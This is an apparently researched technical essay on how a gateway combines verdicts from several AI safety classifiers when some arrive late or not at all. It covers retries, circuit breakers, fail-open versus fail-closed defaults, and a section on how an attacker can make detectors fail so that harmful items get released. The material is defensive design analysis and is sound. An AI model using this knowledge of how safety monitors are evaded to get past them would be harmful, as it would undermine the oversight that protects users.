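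Average accuracy is also a weak guide when harmful items are rare. The ten digits in MNIST are about equally common, so a model can't score well by ignoring one of them. In the running example, only one request in 100 is harmful. Compare the 2-of-3 rule with all three verdicts and with C missing on every request, counted as a pass:

| Per 100,000 requests | All three answer | C missing |
|---|---|---|
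| Harmful requests missed | 33 | 280 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 166 | 20 |
| Overall accuracy | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Accuracy falls by a tenth of a percentage point while the number of missed harmful requests rises more than eightfold. Operators testing a shorter deadline should therefore measure the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

### Rebuilding a late verdict from other requests

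In *Parity Models*, Kosaian, Rashmi and Venkataraman (2019) tried to reconstruct a late prediction. They borrowed the idea from data storage, where a system can save the sum of two numbers and recover either number by subtracting the other from the sum.

Suppose two requests go to two copies of the same detector. The gateway also adds the two inputs, pixel by pixel if they are images, and sends the sum to a third model, the parity model. Kosaian and colleagues train that model to output the sum of the detector's scores for the two inputs. If the first request scores 0.1, the second is late and the parity model outputs 1.0, the gateway estimates the second score as 0.9. One parity model can serve two copies of the detector, so this method needs half as much extra hardware as duplicating every request.

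Reconstructing predictions from pairs of requests lowered accuracy by at most 6.5% on image and speech classification. Kosaian and colleagues also found that the time within which 99.9% of predictions arrived was 38% to 48% shorter with parity models than when the same number of machines ran more copies of the original model. Grouping three or four requests instead of two saves more hardware but makes the reconstructions less accurate.

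The method doesn't transfer easily to safety decisions. It can't rebuild C's verdict from those of A and B, because it relies on other requests to the same detector. It also fails in an outage that stops every copy of that detector. The method adds inputs together, which produces another image when the inputs are images but has no obvious meaning for sentences, and the study didn't test text moderation. If one request in 100 is harmful, only about 2% of random pairs contain a harmful item, so ordinary traffic would give a parity model few harmful examples to train on. Its average accuracy could again hide most of its errors on harmful items. An operator who tried the method would need to treat a reconstruction as a separate, weaker detector with its own measured error rates.

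A small, fast backup detector seems more practical. Kosaian and colleagues tested a backup image model that was about as accurate as the reconstructions but only 1.15 times as fast as the main model on GPUs. It ran on half as many machines and received every request, so queues built up. Safety classifiers differ much more in speed. GLiGuard is 7 to 17 times as fast as the larger Qwen3Guard, and its average F1 on harmful prompts is 87.7 out of 100, compared with 88.7 for Qwen3Guard. These figures come from GLiGuard's developers, so operators should check them on their own traffic.

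### How retries can keep a detector overloaded

Retries can recover verdicts lost to brief faults, but they rarely help when the item itself caused the failure. If an item crashes one copy of the detector, each retry can crash another. Google's large search systems limit this danger by trying a request on one or two servers before sending it to thousands.

Retries also multiply when more than one layer of the system retries. If LiteLLM's gateway makes six attempts (the first plus its maximum of five retries) and the application that calls it tries each request three times, one user message can produce 6 × 3 = 18 calls to a detector that is already failing.

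To see how this can prolong an outage, suppose C can check 100 items a second and receives 80. It handles calls in order and finishes each one even if the gateway has stopped waiting. A fault slows C to 40 items a second for 20 seconds, and 800 calls pile up. When C returns to full speed, a new call has to wait about eight seconds, but the gateway's deadline is one second. C is now working normally, yet every verdict arrives too late. What happens next depends on the retries:

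| Retry rule | Calls per second while every call times out | What happens to the queue |
|---|---|---|
| No retries | 80 | Shrinks by 20 a second and clears in 40 seconds |
| Up to two retries per request | 240 | Grows by 140 a second |
| Retries make up at most 10% of calls | 89 | Shrinks by 11 a second and clears in about 72 seconds |

With two retries, the overload continues after the fault that started it has gone. Bronson and colleagues (2021) named this pattern a metastable failure in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*. A trigger, such as the slow 20 seconds, starts the failure, and a sustaining effect, such as the retries, keeps it going after the trigger is removed.

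Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them. The outages most commonly lasted four to ten hours, and in over 55% of cases engineers had to reduce the load directly, for example by dropping requests. Companies mostly publish reports on serious outages, so the typical metastable failure may be shorter. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), by employees of a large cloud provider, calls these failures rare and says that retries and similar mechanisms prevent or limit the vast majority of other failures.

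Restarting software can overload a system just as retrying can, as happened in Google's outage of June 2025. According to the incident report reproduced by Ventrata, many copies of the failed program restarted together in the largest regions and overloaded the database they all needed. The program lacked randomised exponential backoff, which makes each copy wait longer after every failed attempt and adds a random delay so that the copies don't try again at once. Engineers had to slow the restarts and send some of the traffic to other databases.

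#### Limits that help

The 10% limit in the table is a retry budget, taken from an example in a conference talk published by USENIX (2018). A budget works only if the detector has spare capacity. If C received 95 new requests a second instead of 80, a 10% budget would allow about 106 calls a second, which is more than C can handle, so the queue would keep growing.

Backoff gives an overloaded detector time to recover, but recovery may take several seconds, and a live chatbot request may have only one second for safety checks. The Retry-After header counts in whole seconds, so even its shortest nonzero wait would use up that time. A live request therefore usually has time for one quick retry, which is meant for brief faults. Longer backoff suits items on hold, which the gateway can retry in the background.

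The detector can also avoid overload by rejecting calls it has no time to answer. Rejecting a call should take far less computing than answering it, since a guard model may need 400 milliseconds of computing time to answer. Google's *Handling Overload* points out that rejecting a request can take almost as much computing as answering it when the answer needs only a quick lookup in memory. If the operator runs the detector, the gateway can send the deadline with each call so that the detector can discard expired calls.

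### When a circuit breaker removes a detector

A circuit breaker is software that stops calling a service after too many failures. Engineers call the breaker "open" when it blocks calls, which is unrelated to whether the gateway fails open. After a pause, the breaker lets a few trial calls through and resumes normal service if they succeed. The pause gives an overloaded detector time to recover and spares users from waiting for a verdict that won't arrive.

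But an open breaker also removes the detector from the vote on every request. In the running example, the ensemble normally fails to reach a quorum of two on about 50 requests in 100,000. With C's breaker open, A and B must both answer, and the ensemble fails to reach the quorum on about 1,500.

The gateway needs to report that it never called C, so that the system can switch to the rule the operator chose for A and B alone. As in any outage, the system should also stop treating a missing verdict from C as evidence of harm. The breaker should count server errors and timeouts but not refusals. Otherwise, a run of items that the judge refuses could remove it from every other user's requests.

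Sending C's traffic to a backup can spread the overload. In an example from Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, one of two server clusters fails and its traffic moves to the other, which then handles fewer requests successfully than it could before. Microsoft's *Design throttling to improve resilience* warns that limiting traffic only at the gateway can protect one component while shifting the overload to others. If the backup detector can't handle all of C's traffic, the gateway should send it only the requests on which A and B disagree.

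The trial calls can use copies of requests the gateway has already decided. Users then don't have to wait for a detector that may still be broken, and the operator can compare C's verdicts with earlier ones before giving it a vote again.

### What can a late verdict still change?

Artificial Analysis notes that a check on the user's prompt can often run alongside the main model. If the model takes two seconds to produce its first word, the prompt check can take nearly two seconds without delaying the user. A check on the output, however, may require the gateway to hold back text.

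Many chatbots stream their answers, showing each word as the model produces it. If the gateway checks the text while showing it, the delay in checking determines how much more the user sees before a flag takes effect. At 50 tokens a second, a detector that takes 430 milliseconds lets through about 21 more tokens, or roughly a sentence. A judge that takes ten seconds lets through 500, which may be the whole answer.

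The gateway can instead release the answer in checked pieces. If it checks a 500-token answer in ten pieces and each call independently has a 1% chance of being late, 9.6% of answers will have at least one late call with one detector, and 39% will with five. Short pieces also give the detectors less context, so the gateway still needs to check the full text.

Some effects are easier to reverse than others:

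| What happened before the flag arrived | Can the gateway undo it? |
|---|---|
| The model wrote text that the gateway is still holding | Yes, by discarding the text |
| The user saw part of an answer | Only partly; the gateway can remove the text from the screen, but the user may have read or copied it |
| The application passed the text to another program | Only if that program can reverse what it did with the text |
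| An agent read a web page | Mostly; the gateway can discard what the agent read, but the website has already received the request |
| An agent changed a file and kept the old version | Yes, by restoring the old version, unless someone has already used the new one |
| An agent sent an email or published a post | No; deleting a post doesn't recall the copies people have made |

This table suggests that the deadline should depend on the action as well as on elapsed time. An agent can read and draft while a check is running, but the gateway should wait for the verdict before letting the agent send or permanently delete anything. Clipper assumes that a late answer is worse than an inaccurate one, which makes sense for choosing an advertisement but not for sending an email that can't be recalled.

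The gateway should store verdicts even when they arrive too late to affect the original decision. A late flag can still stop the rest of an answer or prompt a review of the conversation. If the log records when each verdict arrived, the operator can also test a longer deadline by replaying a week's decisions with an extra 500 milliseconds and counting how many would have changed.

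## Can an attacker change the outcome by making detectors fail?

An attacker can change the outcome by making detectors fail if the aggregation rule treats a missing verdict as weaker evidence than a flag. Each failure can then remove a flag from the count, which may be enough to release a harmful item. A rule that treats a missing verdict as at least as serious as a flag prevents this, but it lets an attacker block harmless traffic by causing the same failures.

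To work out when each of these happens, suppose an attacker can silence up to f detectors of their choice on any item. The attacker can't forge verdicts, so any verdict that arrives is the one the detector would have given anyway. The gateway works normally.

### When silence can't turn a block into a release

The main result needs two conditions on the rule:

1. Changing a pass to a flag never turns a block into a release.
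2. Changing a flag to a missing verdict never turns a block into a release.

Every k-of-n rule meets condition 1. Condition 2 depends on how the operator counts missing verdicts.

If both conditions hold, an attacker can never turn a block into a release by silencing detectors. An item that the gateway would block if every detector answered stays blocked when the attacker silences one of them. If that detector would have flagged the item, its flag becomes a missing verdict, and the item stays blocked by condition 2. If it would have passed the item, changing the pass to a flag keeps the block by condition 1, and changing that flag to a missing verdict keeps it by condition 2. The same reasoning applies to each further detector the attacker silences. This argument doesn't depend on f, so the result holds even if every detector is silent.

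Condition 2 is also necessary. Suppose a combination of verdicts leads to a block, but replacing one detector's flag with a missing verdict would lead to a release. An attacker who can make that detector fail can then get any item with that combination of verdicts released.

An operator can test a rule by trying every combination of verdicts:

```python
from itertools import product

def find_unsafe_silences(rule, n):
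    found = []
    for v in product(["flag", "pass", "missing"], repeat=n):
        for i in range(n):
            silenced = v[:i] + ("missing",) + v[i+1:]
            if rule(v) != "release" and rule(silenced) == "release":
                found.append((v, i))
    return found
```

If the list is empty, an attacker can't turn a block or a hold into a release by making detectors fail, no matter how many fail. Three detectors have 27 combinations and ten have 59,049, which a computer can check in seconds.

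A rule that meets condition 2 can block harmless items when verdicts are missing. If a k-of-n rule counts missing verdicts as flags, it blocks a harmless item that draws one flag when k − 1 other verdicts are missing, and it blocks everything when k verdicts are missing, as in an outage. An attacker gains nothing by blocking their own requests, so this matters mainly when they can disable a detector that other users share.

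A rule that must always block or release will sometimes wrongly do one or the other when a verdict is missing. Under 2-of-3, C's verdict settles the vote when A and B disagree. If C returns no verdict, the gateway can't determine which way C would have voted, so either decision will sometimes be wrong.

### How many flags survive if silence counts as a pass?

Many gateways count a missing verdict as a pass, which breaks condition 2 but still gives some protection. Suppose an item would draw F flags if every detector answered. The attacker can remove at most f of them, so at least F − f remain. A k-of-n rule therefore still blocks the item if F − f ≥ k, or:

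F ≥ k + f

If an item would receive at least k flags but fewer than k + f, an attacker who can tell which detectors would flag it can get it released by making enough of those detectors fail.

In the running example, k is 2 and n is 3. An attacker who can silence any one detector can release every item that draws fewer than three flags, and one who can silence two can release everything. The table shows both ways of counting a missing verdict:

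| What the attacker can silence | Silence counts as a pass: harmful items caught | Silence counts as a flag: harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.7% | 0.17% |
| C only | 72% | 3.0% |
| Any one detector, chosen for each item | 68.4% | 7.8% |
| Any two detectors | 0% | 100% |

The catch rates are for ordinary harmful items. An attacker who also rewords an item to get past the detectors would do better.

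Ignoring missing votes and requiring a majority of the rest falls between the two. With five detectors, blocking an item normally takes three flags. If an item would get exactly three, an attacker can get it through by making one of the flagging detectors fail, because two flags out of four are not a majority. An item that would get four flags stays blocked even if two of the flagging detectors fail, because two out of three is a majority. If missing votes counted as passes, an item would need all five flags to stay blocked after two such failures.

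A weighted rule can also resist silencing if it treats a missing verdict as strong enough evidence of harm. With the earlier blocking threshold of 16.7%, suppose A flags an item, B passes it and the attacker silences C. If the rule treats C's silence as uninformative, the probability of harm is 8.4% and the gateway releases the item. Multiplying the odds of harm by 5 to account for the silence raises the probability to 31%, so the gateway blocks the item.

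This protection can disappear in an outage. Operators have good reason to stop treating a missing verdict as evidence when a server is down, but an attacker who can cause the outage then gets the 8.4% case. Operators worried about this can have the gateway block any item that A or B flags while C is down, and accept the extra false alarms.

### Silent detectors and lying detectors

Engineers who design fault-tolerant computers treat a missing value differently from a wrong one. *A Formally Verified Algorithm for Interactive Consistency Under a Hybrid Fault Model* (Lincoln and Rushby, 1993) examines a model that Thambidurai and Park published in 1988. The model separates faults that everyone can recognise, such as a missing or garbled message, from faults that produce a believable but wrong value.

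A vote can survive more missing values than wrong ones. If s of n members give the same wrong value and b give none, n − s − b correct values remain. These form a simple majority of the values returned if n − s − b > s, which means n > 2s + b. A wrong member counts twice because it removes a correct value and adds a wrong one. Five members can therefore withstand two wrong members, one wrong and two silent members, or four silent members. Thambidurai and Park's full bound is n > 2a + 2s + b + m, where a is the number of members that send different wrong values to different recipients and m is the number of extra rounds of messages.

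An operator can't use these totals to decide how many classifiers to run, since working classifiers often disagree. But the distinction shows why recording a missing verdict as a pass is a mistake. It turns a fault that the gateway could recognise into one that it can't, and gives an attacker who can only stop detectors from returning verdicts the same power as one who can forge passes.

Discarding missing values can be dangerous too. Thambidurai and Park's algorithm did this before taking a majority, and Lincoln and Rushby found that it could fail with five processors. In their example, the processor that should send a value is silent, and one of the four receivers falsely reports that a value arrived. Each honest receiver ends up with three reports that nothing arrived and one false value. The algorithm discards the three reports and accepts the false value, and adding more honest processors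 doesn't prevent this.

A gateway that takes a majority of whatever verdicts arrive has a similar weakness. If an attacker makes A and B fail, the outcome depends on C alone, and any item that C misses gets through. Requiring at least two verdicts prevents this. Lincoln and Rushby also thought they had proved a repair of their own correct, but it was faulty, and computer-checked proofs later led them to a correct one. Their experience is a good reason to test even a simple rule exhaustively.

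### Why ordinary failure rates don't describe an attacker

In the running example, C returns no verdict on 3% of requests. If those failures are random and count as passes, the ensemble releases about 0.7% of harmful items that the full vote would have blocked. If an attacker can make C fail every time, it releases 24.7%, about 33 times as many. The 3% figure measures how often C fails by accident, so it doesn't limit how often an attacker can make it fail.

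*Programming Satan's Computer*, by Anderson and Needham, describes a network under an opponent's control as a computer that gives wrong answers "at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier (2001) contrasts this with ordinary reliability engineering, which deals with random errors, in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*. A security analysis should start by identifying which detectors an attacker could disable, though measured failure rates are still useful for planning capacity.

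Even random failures can help someone who keeps trying. If C fails independently on 3% of attempts, submitting the same item 23 times gives a slightly better than even chance of at least one failure. The gateway can store C's earlier flag and apply it when the identical item returns. That doesn't work if the user changes the wording, so the gateway also needs to count C's failures for each user.

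#### What happened with web certificates

Web browsers had the same problem. A website proves its identity with a certificate from a certificate authority, which can revoke the certificate if, for example, someone steals the site's secret key. Browsers used to check with the authority whether a certificate was still valid. If they couldn't reach the authority, they accepted the certificate anyway, a policy called soft-fail.

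Adam Langley, an engineer who worked on Google's Chrome browser, explained the weakness of soft-fail in ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012). Anyone who could intercept a user's connection to a website could usually block the revocation check as well. Langley compared soft-fail to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash" because the check worked most of the time but failed when an attacker was present, which was when users needed it.

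Browser makers had practical reasons for soft-fail. Hotel Wi-Fi, for instance, often blocks access to the authority until the user signs in, so a strict browser would have refused to open the login page. An outage at an authority could also have made many websites unreachable. The checks were also slow, taking a median of about 300 milliseconds and an average of nearly a second.

Chrome planned to send browsers a list of revoked certificates in advance, through its normal update system. An attacker would then have to block updates continuously from the moment of revocation, instead of blocking one check during the attack. The list was incomplete, but it was still better than soft-fail checking, according to ImperialViolet (2014).

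If a gateway uses a small local classifier or a stored list of known harmful items, an attacker can't disable that check by overloading a remote service.

### A hold moves the pressure to the review queue

If the gateway can hold items and uses the early-decision rule, an attacker who silences detectors can turn decisions into holds but cannot cause wrongful releases or blocks. This is because the rule allows a decision only when no missing verdict could change the result.

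But those holds can add up. With ordinary failures, the 2-of-3 rule leaves about 240 of every 100,000 requests undecided. If an attacker stops C from returning any verdicts, the number rises to about 4,640, because every disagreement between A and B needs a retry or human review. If the attacker stops two detectors, the gateway has to hold every request.

*Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about certifiers, programs that check whether small changes to an input could alter a model's answer. When the certifier can't guarantee an answer, the system abstains and relies on a fallback. Since an attacker can trigger abstention repeatedly, the fallback must handle the system's full load. A team of reviewers hired for 240 cases can't do that, so the operator has to reduce the number of failures an attacker can cause.

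### How can an operator limit induced failures?

*From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that outside content can greatly slow language-model guardrails, and that a hard limit then forces a choice between bypass and lost service. The defences below make that choice less frequent.

#### Bound the cost of each check and still return a verdict

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) favours limits on computation over attempts to recognise hostile inputs. A harmless but difficult item can take as much computation as a hostile one, and a limit works without telling them apart. However, a limit may stop the detector before it reaches a verdict. Gu and colleagues found no defence that researchers had tested against an attacker who adapts to it, so the results below show how well these methods work in ordinary use and only suggest how they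 would perform under attack.

How much an attacker must slow a detector to cause a timeout depends on the detector's normal speed. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) measured an average of 0.664 seconds for a detector that writes out its reasoning and 0.067 seconds for one that doesn't. With a one-second deadline, an attacker would have to make an item take about 1.5 times the average to time out the reasoning detector, and about 15 times the average to time out the other.

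In tests on programming tasks, *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) found that models didn't reliably keep to a token budget stated in the prompt. Software that ended the reasoning at a fixed point and left room for an answer controlled its length better. For most models, accuracy rose sharply over the first few thousand tokens of reasoning and then began to level off, but the best limit varied by model and task.

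The token limit has to leave room for the verdict. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) limited reasoning models to 16 tokens in total, and the models used them all on hidden reasoning and returned empty replies. With 500 tokens, they classified the test items almost perfectly. A gateway that used the smaller limit and treated empty replies as safe would have released every harmful item.

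Some detectors avoid this by giving the verdict before the explanation. The software can then cut off the explanation without losing the verdict, but the detector can't use the explanation to improve the verdict. Another method keeps the reasoning inside the model as a short series of numerical states. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that updates these states up to a fixed number of times and then has to answer. Its largest version took 57 milliseconds per item, compared with 792 for a similar model that writes out its reasoning, and had a slightly higher average F1 (84.9 out of 100, compared with 84.0).

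In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026), cutting such a detector's reasoning steps from the full six to none lowered its F1 from 83.8 to 80.9 and its latency from 342 to 236 milliseconds. Losing about three points of F1 is usually much better than losing the verdict, so an operator could reduce the number of steps during an overload instead of letting calls time out.

#### Keep one fast detector with a predictable running time

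A probe is a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations, the numbers that model computes while processing text. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built one with about 350,000 parameters for Reflection AI's Beam model. The probe does the same amount of work for every token, however long the conversation is, and nothing in the text can make it reason for longer.

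The team chose difficult harmless conversations for validation and set the probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of them. At that threshold, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in the test set, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. Running the probe on one additional GPU reduced the main model's output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users.

Only an operator who runs the main model can use such a probe, and this one covers only cyber misuse. Language models labeled all of its training data, so it may have learned their mistakes. Alfano and colleagues note that probes used alone are usually less accurate than language-model classifiers. A probe is therefore most useful as a backup verdict when a slower judge fails. Single-pass text classifiers such as LeanGuard can do the same job for operators who use a hosted model.

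The software around a fast detector can still cause delays. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a library that runs probes while a model generates text and lets the operator choose whether a timeout stops the request. With vLLM, a program that processes many users' requests together, waiting for one slow probe delays every request in the batch. Khatri recommends running probes in the background when many users share the system. In that mode, the library by default discards data when a request's queue is full, so the probe may miss part of the text.

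#### Give each user separate capacity

If all users share one queue, a single user can delay a detector's verdicts for everyone. A common remedy is a token bucket, which gives each user an allowance of calls that refills at a steady rate. With an allowance of 10 calls that refills by one call a second, a user can make at most 70 calls in the first minute.

*GateDrain* (2026) uses such allowances in a system where a small local model sends difficult inputs to a larger one in the cloud. It also reserves some cloud capacity for users who have signed in. Admission depends on identity and place in the queue, so the system does not need to identify hostile requests.

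Per-user limits don't stop an attacker with many accounts. Gu and colleagues report a test in which the designers added one overall limit on requests from users who hadn't signed in. During a flood from many identities, the time within which 99% of legitimate requests finished fell from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But the system rejected 52.1% of legitimate requests from users who hadn't signed in, up from 2.8%. The small local model handled the rejected inputs instead, and estimated accuracy on legitimate traffic dropped from 89.7% to 85.5%.

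*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) recommends limiting the number of requests in a given period, but some requests take much more computing time than others. Sixty calls use about four seconds of computing time if each takes 67 milliseconds, and a full minute if each runs to a one-second limit. An operator should therefore limit each user's total running time as well as the number of calls.

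#### Enforce input limits before any detector runs

Detectors accept different lengths and file types, so one can fail on an item that another accepts. The gateway can prevent this by measuring every item first and refusing or splitting any that exceed the smallest limit. The user then gets a clear error about size, and the aggregation rule doesn't have to handle a missing verdict.

If the gateway splits an item, at least one detector should still read the whole text. Size limits also miss short items that take a lot of compute.

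A limit must apply before the slow work begins. Gu and colleagues describe a video-tracking system in which capping the number of objects that enter the tracking stage cut that stage's time under attack from 139.9 to 12.6 milliseconds. In another version of the system, an earlier step had no cap and took up 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds spent on tracking. A gateway that converts documents or reads text from images likewise needs a limit before that step, as well as one before the detectors.

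#### Track failures by source

A count of all failures shows that a detector is failing, but not whether one user is causing it. Khatri's library includes a circuit breaker that counts consecutive timeouts and errors across all requests at a checkpoint. After five, it removes the time limit on that probe. One user could therefore change how the checkpoint works for everyone with a few requests, although a single success resets the count.

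Counting missing verdicts by source makes such patterns visible. If C fails independently on 3% of requests, a user who makes 50 requests should have one or two missing verdicts. Only about one user in 9,000 would have eight or more by chance. During an outage many users will reach that number, so the gateway should compare each user with others at the same time. For agents, the source may be a website or document that the agent opened. The gateway should record that too, so that failures caused by someone else's content don't count against the user.

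A source's unusual failure rate doesn't prove bad intent. People who send long documents or write in a language that a judge handles poorly will have more missing verdicts. A proportionate response is to count a missing verdict as a flag for that source only, until its failure rate returns to normal. The source then can't turn a block into a release by making detectors fail, and the extra wrongful blocks are limited to that source.

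## What should happen when too few verdicts arrive?

Besides releasing or refusing the item, a gateway that receives too few verdicts can hold it and retry, ask a person, call a backup detector, or let an agent continue with fewer powers, such as read-only access to files.

| Action | What it costs | When it works badly |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Harm, if the item is harmful | When nobody can undo the result |
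| Refuse | A harmless user gets no answer | When the user urgently needs one |
| Hold and retry | Delay | When the item itself causes the failure |
| Ask a person | Delay and the reviewer's time | When an outage sends thousands of items at once |
| Use a backup detector | Money, and usually some accuracy | When it shares the failed detector's network or account |
| Continue with fewer powers | Some harmless tasks stop | When reading alone can do harm, for example by exposing private files |

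*Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, an engineer's article on tianpan.co, suggests using fixed patterns, stored verdicts for repeated prompts, or a smaller local classifier as the backup.

### Working out the choice from costs

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a program that may decline to classify an item. The program should decline when the expected loss from deciding is greater than the loss from declining, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains.

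Suppose releasing a harmful item costs 50, refusing a harmless one costs 1, and a hold costs 0.3 and always ends in the right decision. If p is the probability of harm, the expected costs are:

- Release: 50 × p
- Refuse: 1 × (1 − p)
- Hold: 0.3

Releasing has a lower expected loss than holding when p is below 0.3 ÷ 50 = 0.6%, and refusing does when p is above 1 − 0.3 = 70%. Between those limits, the gateway should hold. If it couldn't hold, it would switch from releasing to refusing at p = 1 ÷ 51 ≈ 2.0%.

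Applied to the probabilities from the weighting example, the limits give these decisions:

| A and B | C flags | C missing, no information | C missing, odds × 5 | C passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | Refuse (99.9%) | Refuse (97%) | Refuse (99.5%) | Hold (66%) |
| A flags, B passes | Hold (64%) | Hold (8.4%) | Hold (31%) | Release (0.5%) |
| A passes, B flags | Hold (61%) | Hold (7.6%) | Hold (29%) | Release (0.4%) |
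| Both pass | Release (0.4%) | Release (0.02%) | Release (0.1%) | Release (0.001%) |

The gateway holds some items even when all three detectors answer. When two detectors flag an item and the third passes it, the item is harmless more than a third of the time, so refusing it is slightly worse on average than holding it. If every detector always answered, these splits would cause about 450 holds per 100,000 requests.

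Missing verdicts leave another 240 or so requests undecided under the 2-of-3 rule, about 11 of them harmful. Releasing them all would result in a loss of roughly 550, refusing them all about 230, and holding them all 72.

#### When holds are slow or reviewers make mistakes

If a reviewer wrongly releases a share m of the harmful items and wrongly refuses a share w of the harmless ones, a hold costs:

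cost of delay and review + 50 × m × p + w × (1 − p)

The limits then move:

| Cost of delay and review | Reviewer's errors | Release below | Refuse above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | None | 0.6% | 70% |
| 0.6 | None | 1.2% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 5% of harmful and 5% of harmless items | 0.7% | 19% |
| 0.6 | 5% of harmful and 5% of harmless items | 1.4% | 10% |

Reviewer errors mainly lower the upper limit. Sending a clearly harmful item to a reviewer who misses one in 20 adds an expected loss of 2.5, while refusing it adds none. With the limit at 19%, the gateway would refuse an item if A flags it and no other verdict arrives (31%), but would still hold an item if A and B disagree and C is missing (8.4%).

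An item with no verdicts has a 1% chance of being harmful, so releasing it has an expected loss of 0.5 and refusing it has an expected loss of 0.99. Holding it is best only if the expected loss from holding is below 0.5. During an outage the queue grows, which can push that loss above 0.5. Releasing is then the best choice, but if people learn that the checks are down and the share of harmful requests rises above 2%, refusing becomes better.

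The limits also depend on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. An operator can check the release limit by labelling items just below it, but distinguishing a harm rate of 0.6% from one of 1% takes several thousand labels.

Limits taken from other sources may be based on different costs. Bhavsar's *Implementing AI Guardrails*, a guide from the software company Splunk, recommends human review for scores between 0.15 and 0.85. If the scores are accurate probabilities, that range is right when both kinds of error cost 1 and a review costs 0.15. With the costs used here, releasing an item just below that range, with a 14% chance of harm, would have an expected cost of 7, compared with 0.3 for holding it.

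The same method applies to restricting an agent's powers. Suppose read-only tools reduce the loss from a harmful request from 50 to 5, but inconvenience harmless users, for an average loss of 0.2. The expected loss is then 5p + 0.2 × (1 − p), which is the lowest of the options when p is between about 0.4% and 2.1%. A request with no verdicts falls in that range, so the agent could start by reading and drafting while the gateway retries the detectors.

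### Arguments for failing closed and for failing open

The classic argument for failing closed comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (the security blog Shostack + Friends reprints the passage). One of their design principles for secure systems is "fail-safe defaults", which means refusing access unless a rule grants it. A mistake in a program that needs explicit permission to grant access usually causes a refusal, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a program that looks for reasons to refuse usually grants access, which may go unnoticed.

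A k-of-n rule blocks an item when at least k of its n detectors flag it. If the rule counts missing verdicts as passes, a broken detector results in fewer blocks. An operator who follows Saltzer and Schroeder would instead specify what an item needs before release, such as passes from at least two detectors.

More recent security guidance takes the same position. In 2025, the non-profit OWASP added "mishandling of exceptional conditions" to its list of the ten most serious risks to web applications. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10* lists 24 weaknesses in this category, including failing open. eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released* summarises the remedy as designing systems that fail closed.

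MITRE's *CWE-636* says designers typically choose to fail open to reduce administration and support costs. Its example is a network switch, which normally sends each message only to the intended recipient. If the switch's address table overflows, it may send messages to everyone, so an attacker who floods the table can read other people's traffic.

For a task with several steps, failing closed can mean undoing earlier steps as well as stopping. Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* (2025) advises rolling back an entire transaction after an error, because trying to repair it partway through can cause worse mistakes. For example, an agent that has withdrawn money from one account but has no verdict on the deposit into another should reverse the withdrawal.

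Refusal isn't always safe. Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, points out that Saltzer and Schroeder were mainly concerned with access to information. A user who doesn't get a document still has whatever they had before. When software controls physical things, a refusal can leave people in danger. In the Finnish city of Lappeenranta, an attack cut a heating system's internet connection but did nothing else to it. The heaters kept rebooting to restore the connection, and this eventually shut down the heating.

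A chatbot's refusal can also do harm. Someone in a suicidal crisis may get an error message instead of a reply, and someone fleeing a flood may need directions at once. Such a service might assign a penalty of 20 to refusing a harmless message and 5 to holding one. With no verdicts and a 1% chance of harm, the expected penalty would be 0.5 for releasing the message to the model, 5 for holding it and 19.8 for refusing it. The gateway could still check the model's answer, and could show emergency contacts if it had to withhold it.

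Failing closed also makes the whole service depend on each check. Tianpan.co describes a typical outage in which the main model works normally, but every request fails for 40 minutes because a safety classifier times out. If the model is available 99.9% of the time, a fail-closed check is available 99.5% of the time, and they fail independently, the service is down for about 53 hours a year instead of nine.

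For some checks, a wrong release does little harm. The Universe of Discourse, a programming blog, gives the example of a video site that had to confirm whether viewers subscribed to HBO, using an old system too slow for the number of requests. The worst likely result of wrongly granting access was that someone would watch a programme without paying, and the author considered this a rare case in which an access check should fail open.

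A large part of Saltzer and Schroeder's argument is that wrongful access goes unnoticed. A gateway can reduce that problem by counting each bypass and alerting the operator, which makes failing open reasonable for minor checks. But an alert doesn't undo a payment, and it may arrive after an attacker has exploited the failure.

### What law and standards require

The EU's AI Act doesn't prescribe either default. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and providers *may* achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans (European Commission, *Article 15*). The Act's introduction gives a fail-safe plan as an example of a technical solution and describes it as a way for a system to interrupt its operation safely when something goes wrong (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 75*). Refusing an item fits that description,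 but switching an agent to read-only tools could too.

Article 15 covers only high-risk systems, so it doesn't apply to every chatbot, and its rules aren't in force yet. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Only one of the technical standards meant to support these rules, on quality management, had been published by October 2026.

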